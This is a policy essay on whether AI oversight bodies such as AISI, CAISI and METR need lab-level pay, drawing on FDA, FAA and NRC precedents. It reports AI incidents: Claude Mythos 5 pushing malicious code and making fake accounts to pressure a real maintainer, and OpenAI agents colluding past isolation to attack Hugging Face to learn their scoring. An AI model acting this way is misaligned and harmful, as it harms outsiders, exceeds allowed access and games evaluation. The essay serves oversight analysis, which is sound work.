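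A generalist with the same documents could have checked that Anthropic had followed its procedures, but probably couldn't have challenged its judgement. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. An overseer who can't interpret such evidence has to accept the company's interpretation or reject it without knowing whether it is wrong.

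So some oversight work does need lab-level expertise, and that work is probably the most important. British MPs came to a similar view in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which argues that the government can't manage AI safety without the right skills and has to keep refreshing them. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the US government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Keeping expertise current is the expensive part, because someone who left a lab in 2024 knows how that lab trained models in 2024, and a public body that hired her would have to keep her up to date or replace her.

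### AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine test of AI models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that some of the AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

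In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected outsiders, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

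To find out why the model had done this, six AISI researchers then replayed the test in simulated copies and studied the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

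Järviniemi and colleagues did this useful work at an institute whose pay scale normally stops at £145,000. A company that sees its model misbehave in a test can say that the model knew it was only a test. The researchers recommend that evaluators still treat the misbehaviour as important evidence, since a model's belief that nobody in the test is real may be wrong or poorly reasoned.

Anthropic studied the same incident separately. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replayed test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. The difference matters a great deal because an improvement that depends on knowing about the test could disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic would like the reason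 to be better training, so it helps that someone outside the company can dispute that explanation.

The incident also counts against AISI, because its own set-up let the agents reach real people. But lab-level pay evidently doesn't prevent this sort of error, since the labs' engineers made comparable mistakes in the same year. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a misconfigured test had connected its models to the internet.

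AISI's other work also suggests that it is technically capable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and several other national institutes, along with independent evaluators, use its free testing software, Inspect.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a small team can do. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work, rather than to steal the answers.

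The team had more than 70,000 messages and files to review, plus about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for three people to read in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The team's expertise also got them better data, because they could tell what was missing. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the team questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the datasets together, the company invited them back. After they pointed out in their second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set.

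Yet OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover, and it excluded earlier incidents from training, a later break-in to its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although the team was satisfied that, apart from redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. The official scope was 18 days, but nearly everything the team reviewed came from the last seven.

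As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, and it let the researchers in voluntarily. METR knows that a company can decline next time. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected judgement calls they made while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Paying METR's investigators more, even $10 million each, would not have removed that pressure.

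The terms of METR's work at Anthropic varied just as much. For its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR had access only to the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In November METR had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk.

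These cases show that some people who understand frontier models will work for less than labs pay. The most METR advertises for technical researchers is roughly half of what most of them could earn at a lab. But these salaries may still attract too few people. AISI and METR can each investigate a few important incidents a year, but it is unclear whether they could examine every major model from every lab.

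### What parity would cost

Paying 100 people OpenAI's average stock pay would cost $150 million a year, 15 times CAISSI's budget and 1.7 times AISI's regular funding. The table shows how many people each institute could employ if it spent its whole budget on pay and nothing on computing, buildings or pensions.

| Pay per person | CAISSI ($10 million) | AISI (about $88 million) | Cost of 100 people |
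|---|---|---|---|
| $194,000 (top of AISI's normal scale) | 51 | 455 | $19 million |
| $286,000 (METR's minimum, mid-2026) | 35 | 309 | $29 million |
| $1 million (estimate for most lab researchers) | 10 | 88 | $100 million |
| $1.5 million (OpenAI's average stock pay) | 6 | 58 | $150 million |

$150 million is a small sum for a lab. OpenAI gave its staff that much in stock about every nine days in 2025. The sum isn't large for a safety regulator either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, spends around $950 million a year, nearly 100 times as much as CAISI. Congress could afford lab-level pay for 100 AI researchers if it considered AI nearly as dangerous as nuclear power.

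Oversight may need fewer than 100 people. Suppose a law required independent assessments of ten AI companies three times a year, and each assessment took five specialists four weeks. That would be 600 weeks of work, or about 13 full-time jobs, which would cost about $20 million a year at $1.5 million each. This is twice CAISSI's current budget but less than a quarter of AISI's. These assumptions are optimistic, since the Hugging Face report took three people four weeks and covered little more than a week of one company's activity. But even if the work took three times as long, it would cost about $60 million.

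Salaries are also only part of the cost of an investigation. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face inquiry. Paying the three investigators at a rate of $1.5 million a year each for the four weeks from their first visit to publication would have cost about the same, assuming they worked on nothing else. An agency without free credits would have to pay for both computing and salaries.

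### Why better pay would not fix CAISSI

CAISI is the clearest case of an oversight body whose main problems have little to do with pay. It has no permanent director, reports informally to the White House and no longer publishes its findings.

Even with $150 million from Congress and 100 researchers hired from labs, CAISSI would need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the public might never learn what it found. ABC News reports that critics fear the centre could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a centre with more money and less freedom to publish would help the government but do little for anyone trying to check the government's own decisions.

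The government agency that crash-tests cars publishes its data and sets national standards, ABC News notes. AI lacks comparable oversight. In September, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them.

Congress could require CAISSI to publish its test results, except for details that would help an attacker. It could also give the director a fixed term, though fixed terms offer less protection since Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025 before his term ended. Very high pay could make independence slightly harder, because a researcher on a government salary of $1.5 million would have more to lose by resigning in protest than one on $197,200, who could earn more almost anywhere else in AI.

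### Medicines, aviation and nuclear power

For decades, regulators in other industries have earned less than the people they regulate. These regulators have worked best when they could refuse approval and the company had to prove its case.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the data from trials that a drug's manufacturer pays for, instead of running its own trials. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency, received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States. She had degrees in medicine and pharmacology, but she only had to keep telling the company that its evidence was incomplete. During the resulting delay, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused birth defects.

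The FDA still had trouble competing for scientists, so in 2016 Congress gave it a special pay authority. It can pay outstanding candidates for scientific jobs on medical products up to $400,000, the President's salary. This is a better precedent for AI than the SEC's pay scale. With the same authority, CAISI could offer a salary well inside METR's range, though still far below what a lab pays. Drug companies' fees cover much of the cost of reviewing their products, so the money doesn't all have to come from taxpayers.

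Special pay doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an agency can have enough expertise available and still overrule it. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, even though ten of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence did not show the drug worked and the other had been uncertain.

Aviation shows the risk of a regulator leaving technical work to industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do many of its safety checks. In 1993 the General Accounting Office reported that the FAA delegated up to 95% of certification work and that its engineers were not keeping up with new technology. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this delegated work.

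Flight-control software on the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

Congress had freed the FAA from most ordinary federal pay rules in the 1990s, so its pay was already more flexible than NIST's, and the case doesn't clearly show that it should have paid more. The FAA would have had a better chance of noticing the change if it had employed more engineers and they had done more of the checks themselves. It also needed Boeing to tell the truth. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees may act on its behalf, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

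Nuclear power relies less on trust. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at nearly every operating plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site without warning, and they have to leave the plant after some years so they don't grow too close to its staff. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down. It pays most of its employees roughly what other federal agencies do, although in 2024 Congress let it offer some exceptional recruits more.

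It can do this partly because the US Navy trains many people to run reactors at public expense. An AI regulator has no similar source of recruits. Universities can teach machine learning, but for the most part only the labs can teach people to train a frontier model.

Inspectors on site don't solve everything either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Months earlier, NRC staff had wanted to order the plant to shut down for an inspection. The agency had the experts, access and legal power it needed, but it agreed to let the plant run a little longer. Its inspector general found that the cost to the owner had weighed heavily in that decision.

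### Alternatives to lab-level pay

The most popular proposal is to give overseers legal rights to information. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a statutory power to access models, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams, propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

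According to The Decoder, METR has said that investigators would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete records of what the models did, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Such powers would have helped AISI during the 17 days in 2026 when it had no access to new models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* refers to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. But a British law may be hard to enforce against companies based in the United States or China. A right to data is also only useful to people who can make sense of it. A company could comply by handing over a thousand transcripts like the ones METR received, and an agency staffed by lawyers wouldn't know how to analyze them.

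Another approach would make the labs prove that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with new drugs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also supports this, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The companies would then do most of the work and pay for the experts. But there is no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial for AI models. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a lab could submit excellent results that are a poor guide to how its model behaves in ordinary use. An agency would need fewer experts to judge such evidence than to produce it, but they would have to be very good.

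Private auditors could do the technical work instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for uses such as critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body then certify them. In 2019, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a broader system in which governments would license private regulators and AI companies would have to buy services from one of them. Because the labs would pay, these firms could afford salaries that no public agency can offer.

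An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to report favorably, because it wants to keep its client. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors to measure pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each mattered, but it is good evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects the result. Random assignment would be harder in AI, where only two or three firms may be able to do the work.

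A public body could also pay a few specialists very well and fill its other posts with generalists. Arnold and Llerena's proposed agency would come close to this, since it would have its own investigators but could bring in outside experts such as METR. The National Transportation Safety Board already works in a similar way. It has only about 400 employees, on ordinary government pay, and gets technical help from the manufacturers and airlines involved in a crash. It lets these companies help collect facts but keeps them out of the analysis.

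An agency that employed ten specialists at $1 million each and 40 generalists at $150,000 each would spend $16 million a year on pay, compared with $50 million if all 50 were specialists. But if three of the ten specialists took jobs at labs, the agency could lose its only expert on some subject. The generalists might also resent colleagues who earned nearly seven times as much, which is one reason civil services have pay scales.

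AI itself may reduce the number of people an overseer needs. METR's investigators could not have covered so many transcripts without it, and models will get better at this work. For now, they make enough mistakes that someone has to check their output. The models also come from the companies under investigation. METR analysed OpenAI's agents using credits and unusually high usage limits from OpenAI, and a company that provides such access can withdraw it. Overseers could use a rival's models, or open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. An open-weight model is likely to be less capable than the labs' best models, but may be good enough to sort through transcripts.

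All these alternatives still require some people with frontier expertise, but a public body can employ fewer of them or have someone else pay them.

### Dependence on the labs and sympathy with them

Supporters of pay parity can argue that poorly paid overseers aren't independent. Officials who don't understand a model have to ask the company what its test results mean, which risks are realistic and which information is too sensitive to publish. Even honest officials can still end up with the company's view, because they have no other. The FAA's engineers knew less about the 737 MAX than Boeing did, and there were too few of them to learn what it knew, though they were not corrupt. The problem gets worse as labs publish less, because outsiders can no longer catch up by reading papers.

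On this view, 100 excellent researchers could easily be worth $150 million a year, or $1.5 billion over a decade, if they prevented one serious accident in that time. An overseer that hires only people willing to take a huge pay cut will also miss some of the best researchers.

Opponents can reply that lab-level pay would make an agency resemble a lab. It would most likely go to successful lab researchers, many of whom believe that their company is careful and that someone worse would build the same technology if it stopped. They have friends there and may want to go back. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for the way regulators can adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or often talk to them, even without being offered a bribe or a job. Opponents can also argue that a person who accepted £145,000 to work at AISI has at least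 shown that she cares about something besides money.

The concern about outlook is only partly right, because lower pay doesn't keep lab people out. Several of AISI's leaders came from labs, and its researchers still publicly disagreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5. Evidence on the revolving door in finance is also mixed. The concern is strongest for an agency that recruits only from labs, and much weaker for one that also pays enough to attract professors, security engineers and nonprofit staff who have never worked at a lab.

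Specialists' plans to return to a lab are a more practical problem, which an agency could use pay to address. It could offer them a high salary on condition that they stay for several years and then wait two more before joining any lab whose models they have tested. Some candidates would refuse, but those who accepted would have less reason to worry about what their old employer or their next one thought of their findings.
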